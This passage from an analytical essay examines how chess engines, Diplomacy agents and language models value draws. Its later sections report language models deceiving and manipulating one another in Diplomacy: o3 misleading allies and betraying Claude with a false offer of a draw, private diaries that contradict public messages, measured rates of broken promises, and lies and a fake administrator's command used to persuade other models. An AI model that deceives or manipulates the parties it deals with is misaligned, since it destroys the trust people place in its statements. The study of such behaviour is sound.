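The Jerusalem event, on November 29, 2025, was the strictest test. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, organizers watched for cheating, and there were prizes for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. Its performance rating without a rook was 2321, against opponents who averaged 2166. The five humans who beat it simplified into winning endgames, which Leela's settings are meant to prevent. All five scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, while some players lost with 90–92%.

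Leela accepted some draws that it might have done better to refuse. The Leela Chess Zero account explains that the settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela's expected score drops below 0.5 and it allows a draw by repetition. That is correct against the assumed opponent but too generous to a weaker one, who might have made a mistake later. The account says that Leela's performance rating rises with the strength of its opponents because weaker players take these draws while stronger ones play on.

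The Jerusalem results don't support the explanation, although there were too few games to refute it. Titled players drew 5 of their 17 rook-odds games, and the others drew 3 of 14.

The queen-for-knight challenge of early 2026 offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds before Xiong won the prize. Participants noticed that draws were fairly easy to get, because Leela generally allowed a repetition when it was still far behind. But a series of draws would have left them level and without the prize, so they had reason to decline draws that Leela would have allowed.

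We can't tell from these results how much of Leela's success is due to contempt. The version that played grandmaster David Navara in March 2024 used an ordinary network with contempt added. Later that year, the project trained specialized networks on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024). The networks, the search and the opening book have all changed since.

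### Search-contempt

A different method builds the model of the opponent into the search. Leela searches by repeatedly following a line of moves from the current position and adding a new position at the end. Each pass updates its estimates, and later passes concentrate on the moves that have turned out best for the side playing them. After a long search, the opponent's predicted replies are therefore the best moves Leela can find.

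Perfect play by the opponent is a poor assumption in odds chess. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that Leela gets better as it searches more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond about 800 positions per move at queen odds, it starts to play as if its opponent were perfect, and its results get worse.

Joshi's algorithm searches Leela's own moves as usual but limits the search for the opponent's replies. When a position with the opponent to move has received a set number of visits, the program freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply. From then on, it picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they prove to be. If the limit is 28 and those visits tried reply A 14 times, B 10 times and C 4 times, the program will keep picking C about one time in seven, even if deeper search shows that C wins a piece. In *Search-contempt implementation of Leela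 Chess Zero*, Joshi, under the username amjshl, gives 28 as a setting for queen odds and recommends higher limits against stronger opponents.

Against one fixed opponent at queen odds, the share of games that Leela won was as follows:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

This is better evidence than the match scores that modeling the opponent helps, because only the search method differs between the columns. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 Elo against humans online.

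Joshi then applied the idea to self-play training in normal chess. A network learns best from games with a reasonable mix of results, but two equal copies of a strong engine draw nearly all the time. When the engine used ordinary search and always chose the best move, Joshi got one decisive game for every 20 draws. AlphaZero's designers dealt with this by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes the program choose inferior moves more often. That produces more decisive games but weaker play.

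Lowering the search-contempt limit has a similar effect on results. Joshi ran 100 games at each setting, with 1,000 positions searched per move. Draws and decisive games were about equally common when the limit was between 5 and 8, and at a limit of 1 there were more than 2.5 decisive games per draw. At high limits both sides soon exchanged pieces and reached drawn endgames. At low limits the games were full of sacrifices, trapped pieces and unusual checkmates. Joshi estimated from a quick look that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times as frequent at low limits.

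Joshi compared the two methods by adjusting each until it gave 1.38 decisive games per draw in self-play, then playing them against each other. Search-contempt won 37 games, lost 17 and drew 46, a lead of 70 Elo. The margin of error over 100 games is around 50 Elo either way, so search-contempt is probably stronger, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Search-contempt doesn't make the openings more varied. At high temperature, every game was unique by move 4. At low temperature, repeats disappeared about as slowly with search-contempt as with ordinary search, and nearly all games were unique by move 20. Joshi concludes that training would still need some temperature early in the game, with search-contempt adjusting the draw rate afterward. The paper also suggests that this could cut the cost of training a top engine from millions of dollars to tens of thousands. Joshi proposes a possible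 training schedule but did not train a network with it, so the saving is a conjecture.

Search-contempt can give up a balanced position to set a trap, as one of the self-play games shows. White had a sound move that kept the game balanced, but the method pushed a pawn instead because the result looked very slightly favorable after only five visits to the opponent's replies. A full search scored the push at −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. The push would be a good trap against an opponent that searched no further than five visits, but it loses to one that searches further.

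### When the estimate of the opponent is wrong

The same thing happened in a tournament in January 2023, when Leela, running an early test version of the rating-based contempt, lost to the much weaker engine Cheese. Engler (2023) explains in *Cheese*, a forum thread about the game, that the rating difference was 660 points, of which the program used 60%. Leela, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at 80% when the prepared opening ended, and the estimate was still 80% after it had made several unreasonable piece sacrifices. Because giving away pieces did not appear to reduce its chances, the search did not avoid doing so. The developers then capped the difference at 420.

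H. G. Muller objected in the same thread that a cap didn't fix the underlying mistake. Muller argued that an engine should prefer a larger advantage to a smaller one however weak its opponent is, and that contempt should only discourage it from simplifying positions it hasn't yet won. Muller also thought a tournament engine should be set for its strongest rival, since it would beat the weak ones anyway. Engler replied that Leela could allow for a low standard of play through its target draw rate, but that the team had been able to set only one target for all its opponents. The current contempt option lets operators set separate values for named opponents.

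Even an accurate rating difference is an average, so the program can't use it to predict what a particular opponent will overlook. It is also unclear how well the rescaled probabilities match real results. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* applied a calibration of 2800 and a contempt of 100 to a game between Vidit Gujrathi and Magnus Carlsen, and found that the probabilities moved in the expected directions, but left open whether they had become more accurate. The same contempt value could also produce different play after an update. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* records that version 0.31 brought the internal rating model closer to human ratings and fixed a bug that had made contempt too weak with some networks.

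*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Playing each option a third of the time is safe against everyone but doesn't exploit an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. The article's example from chess is a knight retreat that Leela chose to avoid an exchange. The retreat worsened Leela's position, and an opponent of Leela's own strength would probably have punished it, but such moves often work against humans.

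Leela's operators take this into account when Leela plays Stockfish. In season 21 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, they scored draws as slightly negative against the general field and removed that setting for the final. Leela Chess Zero lists contempt as 0 for the finals of seasons 24, 25 and 26, all against Stockfish. Leela lost those matches 52–48, 52–48 and 57–43, and at least half the games in each were draws.

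## Diplomacy agents trained to play: how scoring sets the worth of a draw

A draw in chess gives each player half a point, but the value of a draw in Diplomacy, a board game for seven, depends on how many players are still alive, how much of the map each one holds, and which scoring rule the organizer chose. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers trained several specialized agents to play the game. Other researchers have tested general-purpose language models on Diplomacy and on a more peaceful variant called Welfare Diplomacy, but the specialized agents show most clearly how scoring affects an agent's willingness to settle.

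Each player controls one of seven European powers on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. A power starts with three or four centers and one army or fleet for each. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Every unit is equally strong, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a lone defender. It needs support from another unit nearby, which may belong to a different player. At the end of each game year, powers that have gained centers can build units, and powers that have lost centers may have to disband some. A player who reaches 18 centers wins outright, which is called a solo.

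If nobody reaches 18 supply centers, the remaining players can end the game in a draw on any turn, but all of them must agree. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) report that 60.1% of the roughly 156,000 human games they collected ended in draws. Their breakdown by power implies that between four and five players shared a typical draw. When one power pulls ahead, the others commonly work together to stop it. Most of the research uses "no-press" Diplomacy, which forbids messages, so players have to signal through their orders. One way to propose a draw is to order a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

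A joint defense against the leader often produces a stalemate line, a chain of provinces whose defenders support one another so that no attack can break it. Each province borders only a few others, which limits how many units can attack it at once. Defenders who give the right orders every turn can hold the leader at 17 centers indefinitely. A player who wants a solo win has to get units across the line before the others close it.

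Stalemate lines also help explain why rivals sometimes agree unanimously to stop. The usual scoring rules make the game zero-sum, so players who agree about the odds and care only about their expected scores can all accept a draw only when none of them expects to gain by playing on. A solid stalemate line creates that situation. Without one, a unanimous vote suggests that the players disagree about the odds, dislike risk or are tired.

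### Two ways to score a draw

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe the two most common rules. Draw-size scoring splits the win equally among the survivors, however many centers each one holds. Sum-of-squares scoring gives player i

C_i² / Σ C_j²

where C_i is the player's number of centers and the sum covers all players. Squaring the counts gives large powers more than a proportional share.

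In an example position, three surviving players hold 16, 12 and 6 centers. The leader can agree to a draw now or try for a solo win. If the attempt fails, the others push the leader back and the game ends in a draw at 12, 12 and 10. The table also includes a proportional rule, which splits the win in proportion to center count.

| Scoring rule | 16 centers | 12 centers | 6 centers | Leader after a failed attempt | Chance of a solo the leader needs |
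|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Any |
| Proportional | 47.1% | 35.3% | 17.6% | 35.3% | 18% |
| Sum-of-squares | 58.7% | 33.0% | 8.3% | 37.1% | 34% |

To get the last column, let d be the leader's score from a draw now, d′ its score from a draw after a failed attempt, and p the chance of a solo. The leader should press on when p + (1 − p)d′ > d, or

p > (d − d′) / (1 − d′)

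Under sum-of-squares scoring this is (0.587 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371), or about 0.34. Under draw-size scoring d and d′ are equal, so any chance is enough. In the basic rule for chess, later draws dropped out of the comparison because they were worth the same as a draw now. In Diplomacy, a later draw is worth the same only if the scoring rule ignores center counts and the number of survivors doesn't change.

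The threshold is sensitive to how much the leader loses by failing. If the leader lost only one center in a failed attempt, leaving 15, 12 and 7, a chance of about 11% would be enough under sum-of-squares scoring. A failed attempt can also let somebody else win. If there is a 10% chance of that, and any other failure leaves the original 12, 12 and 10, the leader needs a 40% chance of a solo under sum-of-squares scoring and more than 5% under draw-size scoring. The draw-size figure comes from the basic rule with d = 1/3, under which pressing on is worthwhile if the chance of winning is more than half the chance of losing, as in football with three points for a win.

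Draw-size scoring also gives players a reason to eliminate the smallest power before they agree to a draw. If the two larger powers divide its six centers, each one's share rises from a third to a half. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the two larger powers have conflicting interests. If they hold all 34 centers between them, they can draw only at 17 each, because any other split gives one of them a solo win. That draw would raise the runner-up's share from 33.0% to 50% but lower the leader's from 58.7% to 50%, so a leader who can't get a solo is better off if the smallest power survives.

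### Scores as training rewards

Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, a neural network that learned by imitating human games. They then trained a second version through self-play, which requires a numerical reward. A solo win earned 34 points, and a draw split those points in proportion to the centers each player held. The network's reward was the average of this final score and a running score that added 1 for every center gained and subtracted 1 for every center lost.

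A running score like this gives an agent feedback long before the game ends, but it also changes when the agent should settle. In the example, the leader gets 16 points from an immediate draw, which becomes 8 after averaging. A successful solo is worth (34 + 2) / 2 = 18 and a failed attempt (12 − 4) / 2 = 4. If we ignore any discount for delay, the leader needs a 29% chance of success to justify the attempt, instead of 18%. The running score makes the agent more cautious about trying for the solo because it counts the lost centers twice.

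In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) scored a solo win as 1. If nobody had won after about 80 game years, each of the n survivors received 1/n. This is draw-size scoring, but agents could not vote for a draw, so they could reach one only by surviving until time ran out.

They also measured how often powers that could attack each other left each other alone in the first ten years. Their self-play agents did so less often than the network that imitated people. Draw-size scoring may partly explain this, since a player risks little under it by trying for a solo win, but the self-play agents were also trained differently and were much stronger, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

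Anthony and colleagues also found that their imitation network sometimes failed to beat an opponent that moved at random, because it ordered all its units to hold, turn after turn, until the game reached its length limit. They traced this to the human data, since people sometimes abandon online games and an absent player's units hold by default. The network had learned to imitate these absent players, so an observer might have wrongly concluded that it was playing for a draw.

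### SearchBot and its draw votes

Gray and colleagues, at Facebook, combined imitation with search in an agent called SearchBot. Its network learned from 46,148 games on the website webDiplomacy and has two outputs. One predicts the orders that a human would give, and the other predicts every power's final sum-of-squares score. On each turn SearchBot does the following:

1. It lists the most likely sets of orders for each power, usually up to five for every unit the power has.
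2. It tries out combinations of these orders. For each one, it plays two or three more rounds of movement with the imitation network and reads off the predicted final scores.
3. It adjusts each power's choices toward the orders that would have done better against the others' choices, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The method is called regret matching.
4. It plays its own part of the result.

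SearchBot's value for a draw came from the scores its network learned to predict, not from a separately assigned number. Under those scores, a draw with 16 centers is worth much more than a draw with 12. But the search covered only orders to units, so it couldn't determine when to vote for a draw.

Gray and colleagues handled this with a separate rule, described in an appendix. SearchBot voted for a draw if it had not gained a center in two years, or if its projected score was lower than what it would score from an immediate draw. The website gave programs no way to vote, so a person submitted the vote once either condition was met. Comparing the two scores is the basic rule from decision theory, with the network's projection as the value of continuing. The two-year condition is a cruder test for a stalemate, and it could trigger a vote even when the projected score was higher than the score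 from a draw.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, winning 16, drawing 43 and losing 57. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with an average of 14.3% for a seven-player game. It ranked 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. This was a strong result in 2020, but by 2022 SearchBot scored only 7% in games against a mixed group of newer agents.

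Most of the people who set up these games chose draw-size scoring, but SearchBot had learned to maximize sum-of-squares scores. Gray and colleagues calculate that it would have scored 30.9% if every game had used sum-of-squares scoring. It won 16 games either way, so the difference from its actual score comes entirely from the draws, which were worth about 0.35 each as the games were scored and 0.46 each under sum-of-squares scoring.

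This mismatch can reverse a decision. Suppose the leader in the earlier example has a 30% chance of a solo. Under sum-of-squares scoring, pressing on is worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.371 = 0.56, which is less than the 0.587 from a draw, so SearchBot would vote to stop. Under draw-size scoring, pressing on is worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.333 = 0.53, and a draw only 0.33. The agent would settle when it should clearly play on, and an observer who knew only the host's rule would call it timid. We can't tell how many of the 43 draws happened this way, partly because every draw also needed the other players' votes.

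SearchBot's endgames are similarly hard to interpret. When one power was about to win unless the others united against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of its games for Gray and colleagues. In one, SearchBot, playing France, failed to turn around and help Italy stop a solo win. Goff blamed "AI greed" and suggested the researchers look at the reward.

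Gray and colleagues point to SearchBot's limited search, which is a more convincing explanation than the reward because SearchBot gets nothing from another player's solo under either scoring rule. Powers have many units late in the game, so SearchBot can consider only a tiny share of the possible order sets. In some positions, the researchers confirmed that none of the sets it considered could have prevented the loss. They also suggest that the network was trained on too few endgames, and that it could not predict how other players would react to an attack because its input was only the board and the most recent orders. An agent with any of these problems may look greedy even if it values a draw correctly.

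Goff found the opposite failure in a game that SearchBot played as Austria. SearchBot collected centers in the east but didn't try to cross the stalemate line, beyond which it would have to find its 18th center. Later, England left St. Petersburg badly defended for four turns in a row, and SearchBot missed the orders that would have won the game. An observer can easily mistake a missed win for a willingness to settle. Goff's comments cover only a selection of interesting games, so they can't show how common either mistake was.

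### Continuation values from self-play

SearchBot's projections assumed that everyone would keep playing like the above-average human players its network had learned to imitate. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead had an agent called DORA learn these values by playing against itself, with sum-of-squares scoring and no human data.

DORA beat top human players at two-player Diplomacy but did poorly in the full game with unfamiliar partners. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, below the average of 14.3%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. When two DORAs came from separate training runs, one copy of either playing against six of the other scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was outnumbered. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can settle into one of many sets of conventions about who works with whom.

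The decision to settle depends partly on the continuation value, which is a prediction about the other players. DORA assigned the same value to a draw as SearchBot did, but its predictions were about copies of itself. It could therefore value a draw correctly and still misjudge whether to keep fighting a particular group of humans.

The next agent, Diplodocus, was an attempt to get the benefits of self-play without losing touch with human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the sum-of-squares score but added a penalty for straying from human play. After a long search, the probability of choosing a set of orders a is approximately proportional to

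τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose it, Q(a) is its expected score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one makes it maximize its score.

For example, suppose humans in some position hold their line 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, although attacking has an expected score 0.05 higher. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives a 29% chance of attacking. With λ = 0.01 the chance is 97%, and with λ = 0.0001 it is practically 100%. Diplodocus models every player as having a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so it can allow for human caution in other players without copying it.

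During training, Diplodocus played against itself with this search. At each position, it moved its value estimate toward the average estimate for the positions that could follow on the next turn, so the final scores gradually influenced its estimates for earlier positions.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that these estimates are more accurate than SearchBot's where precise play is necessary, such as at stalemate lines. A line holds only if its defenders make no mistakes. A network that imitates humans will sometimes give a wrong order and let the attacker through, so projections based on it underestimate how well the line would hold with precise defenders. An attacker that relied on these projections would overestimate its chance of a solo win and refuse draws it should accept. Better estimates of the defenders' play correct this without changing the value of a draw.

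### A tournament with a random clock

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six humans, and nobody knew which player was the agent. To keep games to a few hours, the organizers gave each game a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance each year from 1913. The players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them.

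An unfinished game could therefore end in a draw without anyone agreeing to it, so the agents hardly had to decide whether to settle. By the start of 1912, there was a 59% chance the clock would already have stopped the game. The tournament tested how well Diplodocus played for a good share of a draw that might come at any time, a different skill from recognizing when to offer one.

The clock also lowered the value of long plans. From 1913 on, a plan that had to survive two more new years had only a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of being completed, even if nothing else could go wrong. If an interruption left the leader in our example with the same 12 centers as a failed attempt, 36% would be barely above the 34% chance of success the leader needs. Under sum-of-squares scoring, players had good reason to prefer centers they could take and keep right away.

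Diplodocus-High, the version that stayed closer to human play in training, averaged 27%, and Diplodocus-Low averaged 26%. They ranked first and third on an Elo scale among the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13%. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard error for both versions of Diplodocus was about 4 points, so the results don't prove that either was better than the best humans. The contractor who ran the games also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so too early, so the agents and the humans had planned around the wrong odds.

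Three expert players then reviewed games from each agent without knowing which agent was which. One considered Diplodocus-Low the strongest and noted that time had run out on a few games it was winning. But the expert also said that "it goes for broke a bit too much" for tournament play, and suspected this was because it was playing for the score of each single game. A gamble that raises the average score can be a mistake for a player who needs a steady result to qualify for a final. If the expert was right, a different scoring rule would change how aggressively the agent plays. Another expert disagreed about its gambles, and thought that Diplodocus-Low was very weak and often abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures".

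### Cicero and DipLLM

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played the full game with messages. It used a language model to negotiate with people and a search method related to the one in Diplodocus to choose its moves. According to *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), its designers also used sum-of-squares scores. Under that scoring, the draw in our example is again worth 58.7% to the leader. When Cicero would have voted for that draw also depends on its projected score and on whatever rule turned the comparison into a vote, as the two-year condition did for SearchBot.

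Xu and colleagues built DipLLM by fine-tuning a general language model to play no-press Diplomacy. A power can have dozens of units with about 26 possible orders each, so the model chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. For training data, the researchers had DipNet play games and used a search to estimate the value of its possible orders. Training then gave more weight to orders with higher values.

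DipLLM changed how an agent learns and chooses orders, but it didn't add a new way to decide about draws. Its preferences between a safe share and a risky solo win came from the values in its training data. In the evaluation, Xu and colleagues counted any game without a winner as a draw and again scored it by sum of squares.

The researchers compared DipLLM with Cicero in games without messages, where both agents chose moves directly instead of searching. DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, and the researchers estimated that DipLLM needed about 1.5% as much training data. DipLLM won 22.3% of its games and lost all its centers in 27.4%, compared with 20.5% and 29.4% for Cicero. The two agents survived without winning about equally often.

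Xu and colleagues take these figures as a sign that DipLLM is more aggressive as well as more effective. But an agent that only took more risks would probably be eliminated more often, and DipLLM was eliminated less often. Better play with the same attitude to risk would explain the results just as well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to offer both agents the same draw in the same positions and compare how likely a solo win must be before each agent refuses.

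## Language models playing Diplomacy: peace, passivity and a false offer of a draw

DipLLM and earlier agents learned the value of a draw from scored games. A general-purpose language model has had no such training. It gets the rules, the position and a goal in a written prompt, and how readily it settles depends on that prompt and on whatever tendencies it already has.

In June 2025 the media company Every launched a project in which language models played the full game, including messages, against one another. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, which played seven at a time. Before each set of orders, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. Each model also rated the other players from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally) and kept a private diary (Duffy, 2025, *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*). The diaries let observers compare what a model told the others with what it was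 planning.

OpenAI's o3 won far more often than any other model, largely by deception, according to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), which reports on 15 games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won once, and DeepSeek's R1 came close several times. In one diary entry, o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse".

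Anthropic's Claude models, by contrast, showed "a persistent preference for peace", even when it meant certain defeat, according to Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025). The makers' launch announcement on Product Hunt, *AI Diplomacy*, says Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing.

These are the developers' impressions of a modest number of games, and they don't include a count of how often Claude passed up a good attack. They also mix several traits. Refusing to betray an ally shows honesty or loyalty, but it doesn't show how much a player values an even outcome. A player can keep all its promises and still announce that it wants a solo win, and a habitual liar may be glad to take a draw.

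### A draw that the rules didn't offer

In one game, a Claude model began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Firstpost reports that o3 persuaded Claude to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won. The publication Every describes what may be the same game, in which o3 led a "stop Germany coalition" when Gemini looked likely to win, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and won at the last moment.

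Standard Diplomacy allows a draw if every survivor agrees, so the offer sounded normal. But the rules Every published for its own version list four kinds of order and no vote, and the only ending they mention is a power reaching 18 supply centers.

The project ran on an existing Python program for Diplomacy that could have handled a draw. The program's documentation, *diplomacy.engine.game*, describes a function that checks whether all the surviving players have voted for a draw and another that ends the game in a draw. There is no sign that the project offered this vote to the models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), the research paper that followed in August, lists only three possible results for a player: elimination, survival to the final year, or a win. The prompts in the paper include instructions for sending messages and orders but none for voting.

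So Claude almost certainly gave up an ally for a four-way draw that it couldn't have had. The nearest alternative was for four powers to leave one another alone until the game ran out of time, which would have required all four to keep their word until then.

The basic rule for settling assumes that an even outcome is there for the taking. If it may not be, the agent needs one more number. Let k be the probability that the settlement exists and that the others will keep it, b the agent's expected score if it doesn't hold, and c its expected score if it turns the offer down. Accepting is better when

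kd + (1 − k)b > c, or k > (c − b) / (d − b)

Suppose a four-way draw is worth 0.25, a betrayed player gets nothing, and staying with Gemini is worth 0.15. Claude should then change sides only if k, the probability that the draw happens, is above 0.6. If the rules don't allow a draw, k is zero and Claude should refuse, however highly it values a draw.

Claude could have checked the offer by looking for a draw in the rules or by considering what o3 stood to gain from one. In the prompts that Duffy and colleagues published, each model's main objective is "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." If the June games used similar wording, every player's prompt implied that a draw was worth nothing to o3.

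The order of events also mattered. Claude had to leave Gemini first, in return for a promise to draw later, and the other side was free to attack in the meantime. A draw by vote can't be broken because it ends the game at once.

The same kind of offer appears in *So Long Sucker*, which describes language models playing a board game of that name, which only one player can win. It reports 107 cases where a model's private reasoning contradicted its public statements. In one, a model privately planned to use another player and then betray it, while publicly telling a rival, "I think we can both win if we coordinate."

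### How often the models kept their promises

Duffy and colleagues measured how reliably four models kept their promises in Diplomacy, using eight games for each model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in a model's messages, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises that each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support a unit |
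|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The models kept promises to do nothing much more often than promises to do something. The difference doesn't necessarily reflect honesty, because the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Some of the betrayals must therefore have been mistakes. The judges were also imperfect, agreeing on 84% of messages in a reliability check.

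For a player deciding whether to trust a truce, the reason for a breach hardly matters. If turns were independent, Gemini 2.5 Flash would keep a promise not to attack for five turns in a row about 35% of the time (0.811⁵), and Kimi-K2 about 3%. Real turns are not independent, because a player that has kept its word for four turns is probably more trustworthy than average. Still, a breach rate of 19% per turn is a poor basis for a draw that needs years of peace.

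Kimi-K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, broke one such bargain and was betrayed in another. As France, it threatened Italy, played by the much weaker Devstral-Small, until Italy gave in to its demands, then invaded anyway in the spring of 1908. As Turkey, it agreed to give up Constantinople when o3, playing Russia, demanded it in return for a ceasefire, even though Turkey could still have defended itself. On the next turn, Russia took Constantinople and moved on Ankara, and by the fall of 1905 it had taken Turkey's last center. When o3 asked Turkey to disband its last fleet in exchange for "an honourable exit", Kimi-K2 accepted and volunteered information about Italy's plans.

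Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones. Two games can't establish this, because Kimi-K2's position was also strong in one and threatened in the other. The Turkish game shows why the content of a settlement matters as much as the other side's sincerity. Turkey needed Constantinople to defend itself, so handing it over made the ceasefire easier to break. A truce that left both armies where they stood would have been better for Turkey, even if o3 had been equally untrustworthy.

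In another experiment, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations. Mistral-Small, a weak model, played the other six powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey succeeded 31% of the time. Success meant only that a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have called off an attack.

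### A score without a draw

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. They scored each game as

Game score = Y_alive + SC + (Y_max − Y_win, if the model won)

Here Y_alive is the year of the player's elimination, or the final year if it survived, and SC is its number of supply centers at that point. Y_max is the final year and Y_win the year of a solo win. Years count from 1900, which gives the following scores:

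| Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Solo win in 1915 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 10 | 53 |
| Solo win in 1925 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| No winner, 17 centers | 25 + 17 | 42 |
| No winner, 12 centers | 25 + 12 | 37 |
| No winner, 6 centers | 25 + 6 | 31 |
| Eliminated in 1912 | 12 + 0 | 12 |

The formula has no term for an agreed draw. Players who negotiate a stable peace score the same as players who fight to a standstill with the same number of centers. The number of survivors doesn't affect the score either, unlike in draw-size scoring.

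The score still implies a threshold for settling. Take the leader from the earlier Diplomacy example, who has 16 centers and would fall to 12 after a failed attempt at a solo. Holding at 16 until 1925 scores 41, and a failed attempt scores 37. If success would mean a win in 1915, which scores 53, the leader needs a (41 − 37) / (53 − 37) = 25% chance of success to break even. If the win would come only in 1925, it scores 43 and the leader needs a 67% chance. A player maximizing this score should therefore be more willing to attempt a solo early in the game than late.

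The published prompts included none of this. They stated that only 18 centers would do, which, read literally, makes a draw worthless and any chance of a solo worth taking. A model could therefore lose points by following its instructions and gambling in 1924, while one that ignored them and sat still could do quite well. Mistral-Small averaged 31.1, the score for surviving to the end with about six centers, and the highest average was o3's 41.2. SearchBot had a similar problem, since it was trained under one scoring rule and played under another.

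### What a hold order means

In the first trials, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold, or stay where they were, 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues called the holds "tactically wasteful" and suspected that the models had seen little Diplomacy strategy in training. They rewrote the prompts three times to encourage attacks. The holds therefore may not mean that the model was peaceful or content with a draw.

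| Prompt | Main change | Hold orders by Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Ranked the possible actions and put support for the model's own attacks first | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Described nearly every hold as a wasted turn and failed attacks as useful | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Equated holding with defeat, demanded a plan to capture at least one center, and added examples of support orders | 24.1% |

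Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompts and 9 of 10 with version 3. It also captured nearly twice as many centers with version 3. If the prompts made no difference, a gap in wins that large would appear in about 2% of such comparisons, so the improvement is probably real despite the small number of games.

The extra wins don't show why the models had been holding. A model that held to keep the peace would also win more often once persuaded to stop. But many of the holds were probably poor tactics. Smaller models held most, often more than half the time, and stronger models held less. The program also substituted a hold whenever a model failed to answer in time or kept giving invalid orders, so these failures could look like peaceful play, as players' absences did in the human games that Anthony and colleagues used.

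Holding alone isn't a good way to get a draw, because defending a stalemate line also requires support orders. A player seriously trying for a draw would give fewer plain holds and more support orders, which are harder for a weak model to write correctly.

The new prompts affected the models' skill as well as their aggression. The success rate of move orders rose with each version, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18% more often with version 3. In separate tests with Devstral-Small, adding a short list of legal moves, adding examples of support orders and removing past orders from the prompt each reduced mistakes. The researchers removed past orders because these tended to influence the models, which suggests that some holds may have been copies of earlier holds.

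A few sentences of prompting therefore cut Mistral-Small's hold orders by more than half. The tendency to hold wasn't a firm disposition, and anyone who deploys such a model could easily change it, perhaps without meaning to. Even the original prompts, which the researchers describe as minimal, weren't neutral, because they told the models to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. Nobody tried telling the models that a draw is a good result, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a prompt could make them settle.

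One result hints at a steadier difference between models. As most models gained centers, they increasingly rated the other players as enemies, but Claude 4 Opus did not. This fits the developers' impression of it. But the ratings cover only the model's stated view of other players, and a model that rates its neighbors as friendly may still refuse a draw.

### Whether talking restrained o3

Other players continued to rate o3 favorably even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these friendships made it less likely to take territory from allies, so they ran the same test for o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages.

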